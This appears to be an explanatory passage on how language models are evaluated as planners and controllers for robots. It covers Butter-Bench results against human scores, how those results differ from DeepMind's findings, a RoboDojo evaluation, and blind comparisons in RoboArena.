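Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, examined the planner by itself in October 2025. Its benchmark, Butter-Bench, measures how well a language model controlling a robot handles what Sharrock and colleagues call the messiness of the physical world. The test leaves out the VLA, so poor physical control doesn't lower a model's score. The best language models scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. Models had the most trouble planning a series of movements through space and understanding what the people around them wanted.

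Training in embodied reasoning did not raise the scores, although DeepMind found that such training halved failures in its own test. The two tests required different skills. DeepMind's planner had to give good instructions to the company's own controller, mostly for handling objects on or near a table. Skill at locating objects in an image probably helps much less with social understanding. The different results are a good reason to have outsiders test a planner before trusting it in a new setting.

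The Butter-Bench scores come from models more than a year old, and general-purpose models have since become considerably better at controlling robots. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites an evaluation on 42 tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark with both real and simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 publicly available controllers in the comparison, although it still had difficulty with precise and fast movements. Because it outranked specialised controllers, the term "planner" no longer fully describes what a language model can do in a robot.

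He et al. also describe independent comparisons on real robots. RoboChallenge hosts such tests, and in RoboArena, evaluators at different sites compare two controllers without knowing which is which. Blind comparison protects against developers' bias towards their own models. But a ranking shows only which controller the evaluators preferred, and the preferred controller may still fail at the task.
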